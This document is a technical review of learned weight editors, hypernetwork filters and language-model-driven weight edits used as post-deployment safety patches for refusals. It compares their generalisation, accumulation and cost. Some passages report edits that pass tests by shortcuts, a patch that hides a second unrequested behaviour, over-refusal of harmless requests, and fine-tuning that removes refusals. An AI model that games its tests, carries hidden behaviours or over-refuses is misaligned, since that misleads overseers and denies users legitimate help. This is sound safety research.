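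A penalty does less harm than a limit because it keeps corrections small when their benefit is small. Suppose that a correction of size $d$ raises the expected reward by $gd$ and that the penalty is $5d^2$. The best correction is then $d = g/10$, which is 0.4 when the benefit is large ($g = 4$) and 0.02 when it is small ($g = 0.2$). An editor with a limit of 0.4 and no penalty would make a correction of 0.4 in both cases. The real bounded editors behaved much like this, and at least one part of the correction was close to its limit at almost every decision.

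MEND's locality loss penalizes changed predictions on unrelated inputs, not the size of the edit. A developer could still apply part of a MEND edit by reducing its step size. The benefit might be smaller than for the robot, because MEND can't finish an incomplete correction in a later step.

Some of the bounded editor's success did not depend on adapting its correction to the situation. When the researchers replaced its output with one fixed correction, the average from its training tasks, success fell by only about 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The same replacement lowered the success of the two penalised editors by 12 and 18 points, so they must have learned something about when to correct. A safety editor could likewise do well on a held-out category just by making the model more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

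The three editors made little use of the instruction that told them which task the robot was doing. Giving an editor a different instruction changed success by less than two points, whereas freezing its camera images lowered it by 11 to 16 points. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that similar corrections recur across tasks, for example when the robot lines up with an object. Refusals recur across harms too, but whether the model should refuse depends on what the user is asking for. The robot results are therefore better evidence that wide training can teach an editor to produce a correction than that it can teach the editor where to apply it.

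### A filter for models it has not met

HyperSafe, the learned filter described earlier, had a different kind of wide training, on models fine-tuned with many types of data. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on 22 datasets, ranging from maths problems to news classification, which made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. They trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the resulting models and tested it on the other four, then repeated this with two other sets of four held out. The 12 held-out models differed from the training models in their fine-tuning data.

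The hypernetwork produces a side network for each model. The side network gives every prompt a score between 0 and 1, and a prompt that scores above 0.5 gets a refusal. The table shows the average percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and the models' accuracy on the tasks they were fine-tuned for. The harmful prompts used in training also came from BeaverTails, but they were different from the test prompts. AdvBench and HEx-PHI were not used in training.

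| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 22.4 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 69.3 |
| with one-refusal repair | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| with HyperSafe | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 19.2 | 18.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| with one-refusal repair | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 66.6 |
| with HyperSafe | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 72.8 |

The one-refusal repair, the method from *Safety at One Shot*, restored most of the refusals here too, but it damaged the model's other abilities much more than *Safety at One Shot* reported. On one Llama 3 model, accuracy on science questions fell from 87% to 19%. This weakens the case that developers don't need trained tools, although different settings might have avoided some of the damage. HyperSafe was also trained on far more data, about 7,000 harmful prompts.

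The two unseen benchmarks, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, contain new prompts but mostly familiar kinds of harm. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harmful requests and HEx-PHI has 11, and both cover child abuse, hate speech, violence, fraud or financial crime, adult content and privacy. AdvBench has no categories, but many of its prompts are requests for help with hacking, theft or weapons. HEx-PHI's categories for malware and personalised financial advice are the clearest candidates for new harms, because they have no direct equivalent in BeaverTails.

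HyperSafe seems to have blocked harmful requests even in categories it was not trained on. Without it, the Qwen2 models answered about 31% of HEx-PHI prompts. If it had no effect on one of the 11 categories, the rate of harmful answers would probably have been close to 3%, but it was 0.1%. This is only modest evidence that a learned filter can cover a category it was not trained on, because requests for hacking help probably appear under other BeaverTails labels. The automatic judge is also a moderation model built from BeaverTails, so it might not classify unsuitable financial advice as harmful. Aliev and colleagues could have tested this properly by leaving some of the 14 BeaverTails categories out of training.

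They tested whether the variety of fine-tuned models mattered. Leaving out the models fine-tuned to follow instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out any other group left it at or below 0.15%. They conclude that instruction-following data matters most for safety. But that test removed six of the 18 training models, and each of the others removed only two or three. In a separate test, results got much worse once they removed more than four models, so the number of models may matter as much as the kind.

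Examples of safe prompts mattered too. When the researchers dropped the part of the training loss that covered a separate set of safe prompts, the filter blocked so many harmless requests that average task accuracy fell from 62% to 49%. The rate of harmful answers was zero, so measuring only safety would have missed this problem.

Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without HyperSafe's filter, so even a perfect score would not mean that HyperSafe had removed any harmful behaviour. The filter also has to recognise a harmful prompt, and these benchmarks are mainly plain requests without the attack prompts that SafeEdit uses.

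### Known policies in new combinations

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork that takes a set of written safety policies, on subjects such as violence, self-harm and misinformation, and generates a LoRA that changes a reasoning model's weights. A language-embedding model turns each policy into a vector, a small attention network combines the vectors, and a generator produces the LoRA from the result. The operator can switch off any policy by masking its vector. Eight policies give $2^8 = 256$ possible sets, so one hypernetwork could replace 256 separately trained models.

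Pathmanathan and Huang created training data by putting policies in the reasoning model's prompt and collecting its answers. For each harmful request, they used the relevant policy alone, no policy, all the policies, and all except the relevant one. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce weight changes that gave similar answers without any policies in the prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the hypernetwork raised the share of safe answers from 80% to 97.6% with every policy switched on. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave 93.6%.

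The generalisation test switched off two of three policies at a time, which had never happened in training. GPT-5 judged whether the model's reasoning mentioned each policy. The table shows the change in the number of answers whose reasoning did, again for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | −77% | −52% | +3% |
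| Misinformation and sexual content | −71% | +6% | −36% |
| Privacy and sexual content | +34% | −54% | −31% |

The policies that were switched off appeared much less often, and in two of the three cases the remaining policy was almost unaffected. So the hypernetwork could combine what it had learned about individual policies in new ways. But it had trained on all of these policies, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

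The test differs from safety patching in two other ways. It measures how well the system stops applying rules, whereas a safety patch has to add one. It also counts mentions of a policy in the model's reasoning, which doesn't show whether the model's answers are safe. When the policy on sexual content was switched off, for example, the model mentioned it less in its reasoning but still gave safe answers, which Pathmanathan and Huang attribute to the base model's safety training.

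Testing a new policy would be simple because the input is ordinary text. A developer could write a policy on a harm left out of training, such as dangerous medical advice, and generate weights from it. This seems unlikely to work with so few policies in training. The embedding model can place the new policy near similar ones, but the hypernetwork has only a handful of examples to learn how a policy's meaning relates to a weight change. It could instead have memorised a change for each policy.

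### A general language model as the editor

A general language model can edit weights without having trained on example edits. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and asked Astra to improve Qwen's maths without using gradients. Unlike MEND, Astra could run the edited model, look at the results and revise the edit.

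Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and changed 0.016% of its weights to prevent this. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, as Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming*, a review of the experiments. The edit seems to have let the model use mathematical ability it already had. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck, accuracy went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

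Takehi and colleagues call the method weight-space programming and describe Astra as reading and writing weights natively. Several critics dispute that description of the Qwen edit. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra made the edit by writing Python programs, not by reading the raw numbers. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used a standard optimisation method to find a comparable edit in minutes instead of about eight hours, and it changed an eighth as many weights.

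Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit pushes the model's activations in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. MEND's edits have the same form. Astra worked out the direction by comparing short texts it had written with and without repetition. They then made the edit more effective by training the part that sets how strongly it acts on each input. So even for a fault as easy to recognise as repetition, Astra had not found the best way to decide where the edit should act.

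### How reliable these edits are

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra make 16 separate attempts, covering seven benchmarks, to improve Qwen models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters. Astra kept an edit in ten cases, and nine of those edits raised scores on questions it had not used while editing. It kept the original weights in the other six cases, which was a good choice because the rejected edits would have changed the final scores by only about a point in either direction. MEND has no step for rejecting edits and produces one every time.

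The results were much less consistent than that record suggests. Three attempts at the same maths task with the same small model gained 29, 5 and 27 points. The 29-point attempt changed only 1,023 weights, while the 5-point attempt changed about a million. On the larger model, no edit gained more than about 3 points on the final test. One edit raised the maths score by 30 points on the practice problems but slightly lowered it on the final test.

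Some edits helped with tasks they were not made for. The small model's maths edit raised its score on university science problems by 20 points, while an edit made for those problems raised it by 17. Both edits may have helped the model finish its answers, although Hu and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. If they did, the maths edit transferred because the model had the same fault on both tasks. Similarly, repairing a model's general tendency to refuse can affect many harms.

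*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a much wider range of tasks, but with small networks. Astra passed 83% of 1,461 tests. The 58 tests closest to model editing required Astra to change a network's response to some inputs and leave the rest alone, for example by making a classifier label one breed of dog as another. Astra passed all 15 of these that it could solve from the weights alone, but only 23 of the 43 that depended on real data it had not received.

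That result matters for safety patches because a developer can't show the editor every request the patched model will get. However, these figures are for the original GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on 30 especially hard tests, so the failures may not last long.

There is less evidence on behaviours such as flattery. In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra had to identify which of two small models was the more sycophantic. It failed in all four attempts when it could use only the weights. When it could also see which words the models attended to, it was right in all three attempts, which Maier notes would happen by chance one time in eight. The experiment did not test whether Astra could remove the sycophancy.

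An edit to a model's values can also pass a test by a shortcut. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) used tiny models that chose between keeping a promise to a small group and helping a larger one. An AI assistant designed an edit that made the models favour the larger group in every test. But the edit had only replaced the question "Which option should the group choose?" with "Which option helps more people?" Ji then rescored the answers by a rule that a promise should outweigh a benefit to one or two extra people, and found that the edited models had broken the promise in every case where the rule said to keep it.

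Ji then built a model in which two adjustable weights set the strength of ordinary and formal promises. Changing those weights did not affect the model's choices when the difference in numbers was small, but changed most of them when it was large. Ordinary language models lack these labelled controls, and Ji leaves open whether an editor could find an equivalent. An edit against flattery could fail in a similar way, by teaching the model to disagree with users instead of checking whether they are right.

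### How to test breadth on harms

Nobody seems to have tested whether training an editor on more harm categories helps it edit a category left out of training. A researcher could do this with BeaverTails' 14 categories by training separate MEND editors on two, six and 12 of them, then testing each on the two categories that none of the editors were trained on. The three training sets should be the same size, so that any improvement would come from variety rather than more examples. The main extra work would be writing safe responses for the training prompts.

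The results should be reported as rescues, which are harmful requests that the model answered before the edit and properly refuses afterwards, and harms, which are harmless requests that it used to answer and now refuses. The harmless requests should include some that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how museums recover stolen art. Testing each edit at full and half strength would show whether an apparent failure to generalise was only due to a correction of the wrong size.

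A language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could take the same test. *IWIBench* (2026) has a suitable format: a language model edits Gemma 3 4B without gradients to meet a goal, such as suppressing a word, and a program scores the edit on inputs the editor has not seen. For a fair comparison, Astra would have to start from the same single correction as MEND. It could still have an advantage because it can write its own test cases, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

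Fourteen categories may be too few to show whether a wider range helps. With 16 training tasks, the bounded robot editor gained nothing on the held-out tasks, although the best penalised editor gained 21 points. Splitting broad categories, for instance by separating fake invoices from romance scams, would add variety. But it would not help an editor learn to correct flattery or deception, because every example would still teach the model to refuse.

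## What repeated safety patching demands of an editor

A company that runs a language model for a year will probably discover many harmful behaviours. If it fixes each one with a safety patch (a small change made after deployment to stop one harmful behaviour), every patch alters the model that the next patch must change. An editor could therefore handle unfamiliar harms well and still be unsuitable for repeated patching.

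### How edits accumulate

As Mazzia and colleagues pointed out, a learned editor gets worse as the model's weights drift from those the editor was trained on. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, write that such editors can make only a few updates before they need retraining.

Side effects also add up. Suppose each edit leaves 99.9% of unrelated answers unchanged, and edits disturb answers independently. After 100 edits, about 90% of unrelated answers would be unchanged. After 1,000 edits only 37% would be, and after 8,000 almost none. Real edits disturb some of the same answers, so the decline could be slower, but an error rate too small to notice in a test of single edits can still ruin a model after many edits.

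### Merging many corrections into one

Tan and colleagues avoid long runs of edits by making them all at once. Their editor, MALMEN, uses the same network as MEND but combines the outputs differently. MEND adds up the weight changes it produces for each token. This works badly when two corrections have similar inputs, because each change also acts on the other correction's input.

MALMEN looks for one weight change that has the intended effect on every input. Write $u_j$ for the layer's input at token $j$, $S_j$ for the weight change that the network proposes for that token, and $d_j = S_j u_j$ for the shift this would cause in the layer's output. MALMEN chooses the matrix $S$ that minimises

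$$\sum_j \lVert S u_j - d_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem, and the learned number $\lambda$ discourages large changes. If the columns of $U$ and $D$ are the vectors $u_j$ and $d_j$, the solution is

$$S = D U^\top (U U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

UltraEdit later used a very similar formula without a trained network.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows the difference. Suppose, ignoring $\lambda$, that the layer receives $(1, 0)$ for one correction and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for another. Two refusals might both need the output to rise by 1, while two opposing corrections might need it to rise by 1 for $(1, 0)$ and fall by 1 for $(0.6, 0.8)$. The table also shows the effect on an unrelated input, $(0, 1)$.

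| Corrections | Method | First input | Second input | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | Adding | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two refusals | Merging | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opposing | Adding | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Opposing | Merging | 1 | −1 | −2 |

When both patches are refusals, adding them makes each correction 60% too strong. Merging them gives both corrections the right strength and disturbs the unrelated input less than adding does. When the corrections oppose each other, merging restores their full strength but disturbs the unrelated input two and a half times as much as adding. Patches that are all refusals should therefore be easier to merge than facts. But a patch that stops the model from refusing harmless medical questions could oppose earlier patches on very similar inputs.

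Training MALMEN and using it to edit 16,384 facts in GPT-J took 12.25 hours on one A100 processor. It could edit over a hundred times as many facts as MEND with similar performance. When Tan and colleagues replaced MALMEN's merging step with addition for 512 facts on GPT-2, the share of successful edits fell from 99.7% to 52.2%.

A safety team could still use this approach even though it will not discover thousands of harms on the same day. It could keep the original weights and a list of every correction, and merge the whole list into the original model each time it added one. The editor would then always work on the weights it had trained on. *EMSEdit* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured MALMEN's editing time on Llama 3 at about 0.04 seconds per fact, so redoing 1,000 corrections might take less than a minute. Nobody seems to have tried this with refusals. The team would also still have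 to retrain the editor whenever it changed the base model.

### Training on long sequences of edits

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that earlier learned editors tended to fail after about 100 consecutive edits. Their editor, RLEdit, trains on whole sequences of edits. After each edit, it keeps the changed weights and uses them to compute the gradient for the next edit. Training updates the editor only at the end of the sequence, using the results of all the edits.

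They treat this as reinforcement learning, in which each edit is an action and earns a reward. The reward for edit $t$ is

$$r_t = -\Big( L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \mu^{\,t-i} L_i + \eta \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2 \Big).$$

Here $L_t$ combines an edit loss and a locality loss for the current correction, much as in MEND. The sum re-evaluates the previous $k$ corrections, with $\mu$ giving older ones less weight, and the last term penalises a large weight change $\Delta_t$. The locality loss always compares the edited model with the original one, so it penalises gradual drift even when each edit adds very little.

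Li, Jiang and colleagues tested RLEdit with 8,000 facts from ZsRE, in 400 batches of 20. These are the scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters after the last batch:

| Method | Edited facts | Rephrasings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND, retrained for each new edit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MALMEN | 9.9% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| MALMEN, retrained for each new edit | 12.2% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
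| Fine-tuning | 17.1% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 87.3% | 44.8% |

Retraining MEND and MALMEN barely helped. The accumulated edits may have damaged the model too badly for even an up-to-date editor to work. The retraining may also have been too brief, since it and the editing together averaged only six to nine seconds per fact. But on Gemma-2-9B, with a dataset of claims to mark as true or false, the older MALMEN succeeded on 94.6% of edits, close to RLEdit's 95.4%. How many edits a model can take evidently depends on the model and the task.

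### A second step for each edit

EMSEdit makes each edit in two steps. After the first, it computes a new gradient from the partly edited model and passes this to a second network, trained for that step. This gives the editor some of the feedback that MEND lacks. Li, Ji and colleagues compared it with other methods on 18,000 ZsRE facts, again with Llama 3:

| Method | Edited facts | Rephrasings | Unrelated facts | Seconds per edit, with training |
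|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.7% | 62.3% | 32.2% | 0.16 |
| UltraEdit | 87.4% | 84.3% | 49.9% | 0.06 |
| RLEdit | 90.2% | 88.8% | 42.0% | 0.76 |
| EMSEdit | 95.4% | 93.9% | 42.2% | 0.30 |

EMSEdit made the most successful edits, but UltraEdit, which needs no training, did better on unrelated facts and was five times as fast. Fine-tuning did far better here than in the previous table, so its settings in that table were probably poor. It was also faster than RLEdit in this test, but Li, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.34 seconds for fine-tuning and 0.22 for RLEdit, including RLEdit's training.

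In a run of 12,000 facts, success rose from 89% with one feedback step to 96% with two, then fell to 88% with three and 55% with four. Li, Ji and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting and to excessive updates that make the model collapse.

EMSEdit also needs less training data. After training on 400 facts, it beat RLEdit's best result with up to 2,400. This would be useful for a new category of harm with few examples. However, EMSEdit saves training time partly by dropping the locality loss and penalising only the size of the weight change. That would be a poor choice for a safety editor, because two edits of the same size can differ greatly in which harmless requests they block.

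### Training the editor to protect nearby facts

*TamEdit* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor whose training puts more emphasis on side effects. Training tests the editor after a whole sequence of edits, using rephrasings of the edited facts and questions about related things whose answers should stay the same.

TamEdit's hypernetwork takes the model's internal state for a correction as input, rather than a gradient, and turns it into a weight change. Meta-training provides the hypernetwork's starting weights. Several gradient steps then adjust those weights to each new batch of corrections before the hypernetwork edits the model.

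In the 8,000-fact ZsRE test on Llama 3, TamEdit's edits succeeded about as often as RLEdit's (88.9% against 89.4%), and TamEdit scored higher on unrelated facts (51.4% against 44.8%). TamEdit took 0.55 seconds per edit. In a shorter test, leaving questions about related things out of meta-training lowered the score on unrelated facts from 53% to 38%. This drop supports adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to a safety editor's edit set.

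The result is also evidence about transfer, because Tian and colleagues trained TamEdit on CounterFact and tested it on other datasets. In the shorter test on ZsRE, 88% of its edits succeeded, compared with 51% when the hypernetwork started from random weights, so meta-training on one collection of facts helped with another. MEND-style editors lost much more performance when Zhang and colleagues moved them between datasets for InstructEdit, perhaps because those editors could not adapt to the new corrections.

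All these tests used factual edits. Li, Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Tian and colleagues leave safety to future work. Edits that teach a model to refuse could accumulate differently. Two edits to facts about different people rarely push a model towards the same answer, but 200 refusal edits all push it towards refusing. Their effects might strengthen one another until the model refused far too often, and a test with facts would not reveal this.

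### Harmless requests and general ability

Long runs of edits can damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 factual edits to Llama 2 and tested whether it could still recognise sentences with the same meaning. Its score fell from 81.5 to 34.7 after MALMEN's edits and to zero after MEND's. A zero on a yes-or-no task suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers or always gave the same one. The score stayed at 80.3 with their own editor, HORSE, which removes the part of each layer's change that repeats the previous layer's change. Llama 3 performed about as well on six general tests after 3,000 edits by RLEdit as it did before editing.

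For safety patches, refusal of harmless requests may be a more common problem. *Adaptive Detoxification* gives the example of an edited model that refuses to explain how to aim better with a slingshot. The study extended SafeEdit with a measure of how closely an edited model's replies to harmless instructions match its replies before editing. The table shows the results for Llama 3, with safe answers averaged over SafeEdit's four variations on the edited input.

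| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Similarity of replies to harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | 90.6% | 64.7 |
| DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4 |

DINM had the highest safety score, but it changed nearly all the model's harmless replies, and its edits often cause repetition and refusals. *Adaptive Detoxification* introduced ToxEdit, which edits a copy of one weight matrix and keeps the original. For each request, a simple classifier checks the model's internal state. If the request looks harmful, the model uses the edited copy. Otherwise, it uses the original.

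The classifier provides most of the protection for harmless requests, since the similarity score fell to 6.7 without it. But it can fail on unfamiliar harms. When the researchers trained it without attack prompts, the share of safe answers to the same question in a different attack prompt fell from 99% to 76%. Combining a learned editor with such a classifier might reduce refusals of harmless requests, but both the editor and the classifier would have to generalise.

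Developers may need to check for harmful answers even after edits unrelated to safety, since those edits can change weights that refusals depend on. Banerjee (2025) runs such a check in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, measuring how often Llama-2-7B gives harmful answers in pseudocode after edits to different layers. Testing only a patch's intended improvement is also not enough. Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* that a patch can pass such tests and still carry a second, unrequested behaviour.

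### How long a patch lasts

A safety patch has to survive later patches, and RLEdit's results are encouraging on this point for factual edits. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested all 8,000 edits only after making the last one, so most of the early edits must have survived thousands of later ones.

A test with two safety patches went less well. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama 2 produce less toxic text, then trained the same add-on to reduce gender bias. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 100% to 43% after the first stage, then rose to 58% after the second, even though they had mixed examples from the first stage into the second to prevent this.

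A patch also has to survive ordinary training, since a company may fine-tune its model for new tasks. No known test shows whether a learned editor's refusals last through such training, and evidence from other methods gives reason for doubt. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the abilities that Orgad and colleagues had pruned. Even harmless data can weaken refusals, as it did in the models that HyperSafe was built to repair. MEND's losses don't reward edits that resist later training, because they measure the model immediately after the edit.

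A developer could extend RLEdit's training to cover this by putting ordinary fine-tuning steps between the edits in each training sequence and then checking whether the earlier corrections still hold. The editor might then learn to make more durable changes, at least against the kinds of fine-tuning used in its training. In the meantime, a company can keep every corrected request as a test and rerun the tests after each change to the model.

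### Prefixes, adapters and filters

Arif and colleagues' add-on is a trained prefix of 50 artificial tokens that goes before every prompt. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, so the prefix has about 200,000 parameters, and training changes only these. The patched model first learns to imitate a safer model's answers, and then DPO trains it to prefer those answers to its original ones.

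In the main test, Arif and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue each prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The prefix lowered this share from 99.2% to 12.5%, but similar prefixes for the same model left it at 18.3% and 43% in two of their other experiments, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

They also compared the prefix with LoRA adapters trained on the same data:

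| Patch | Parameters | GPU-hours to train | Fall in toxicity | Slowdown in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 1.7 | 69% | 2.5% |
| Small LoRA | 2.5 million | 2.0 | 69% | 22.5% |
| Larger LoRA | 40 million | 2.3 | 73% | 24% |

The small LoRA worked as well as the prefix, and the larger one worked slightly better. A developer can usually avoid the slowdown by merging a LoRA into the model's weights. The prefix is easier to distribute than the whole model, since it takes up under 5 megabytes and the model takes up 13 gigabytes. Training the safer model took roughly 96 GPU-hours.

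Prefixes cut the share of unsafe answers from about 70% to zero on three models. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

Arif and colleagues found prefixes hard to combine. When they averaged the toxicity and bias prefixes, every prompt led to toxic text again, and 83% of prompts did so when they instead kept the first prefix fixed and trained a second one to go with it. Patches can therefore interfere with each other even when they don't edit weights.

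A prefix needs a safer model to imitate and, in this case, about 1,000 examples, whereas a trained editor needs only one correction. But a company can withdraw a prefix, or an external filter such as HyperSafe, at once without changing the model's weights. Neither the prefix nor the filter helps once someone else has the weights. No study seems to have compared prefixes, filters and learned editors on the same newly discovered harm.

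### When training an editor pays for itself

Let $T$ be the time it takes to train an editor, $e$ the time for one edit, and $f$ the time to fix one fault by another method. If the editor fixes $n$ faults before it needs retraining, it saves computing time when

$$T + ne < nf, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{T}{f - e}.$$

Ju and colleagues spent 48.5 hours training MEND for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training EMSEdit took 0.19 seconds per fact in the 18,000-fact test, or about an hour in total. One edit takes a fraction of a second, so $e$ hardly matters. For $f$, the one-refusal repair in *Safety at One Shot* took a minute or two, taken here as 90 seconds, and a prefix took 1.7 hours. The table gives the number of faults at which the editor breaks even. The figures are rough because the processors differed.

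| Alternative to the editor | Editor that trains for 48.5 hours | Editor that trains for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one refusal | 1,940 faults | 40 faults |
| A new prefix for each fault | 29 faults | 1 fault |

Retraining multiplies these numbers. Suppose a company has to train its editor for each new version of its model and again for each new category of harm it discovers. With two versions and four categories in a year, it would train the editor six times. To break even with fine-tuning on one refusal, the slower editor would then have to fix 11,640 faults a year, or about 32 a day, and the faster one 240 a year.

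If every new fault required retraining, $n$ would be 1, and the editor would be worthwhile only if training it took less time than fixing a single fault another way. An editor that handles unfamiliar harms can go longer between rounds of training, so the economic case for learned editors, like the safety case, depends heavily on this ability.

For models of this size, computing costs are unlikely to decide the choice between an editor and fine-tuning. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 48.5 hours costs $97. People's time costs far more, because they have to write thousands of refusals for the edit set, along with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. They also have to test every patch, whichever method produced it. Saving 90 seconds with an editor matters little if the tests take an hour. To justify its training, the editor would have to miss fewer harmful requests than fine-tuning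 or block fewer harmless ones, and nobody has yet shown that it does so on new kinds of harm.

### What a company could reasonably do now

SafeEdit's results best support using an editor to temporarily patch a model against a newly popular attack prompt. The company applying the patch should first train the editor on refusals for the same base model, and serve the model through its own interface so that users cannot undo the patch. It should remove the patch once it has a broader fix.

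For other harms, a company could compare a learned editor's patch with one made by fine-tuning, testing both on rewordings of the harmful request, similar harmless requests, general abilities and all earlier corrections. If neither passed, the company could use a filter instead while it collected more examples. This would be reasonable even for an unfamiliar category of harm, because the company would be relying on the tests rather than assuming that the editor generalises.

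Using MEND for hundreds of successive patches would be hard to defend, given its poor record with editing facts. RLEdit and its successors might manage that many, but a company would have to test them on refusals first. Relying on any of these editors to make a model's weights safe to publish would be even harder to defend, because fine-tuning could undo the edits.
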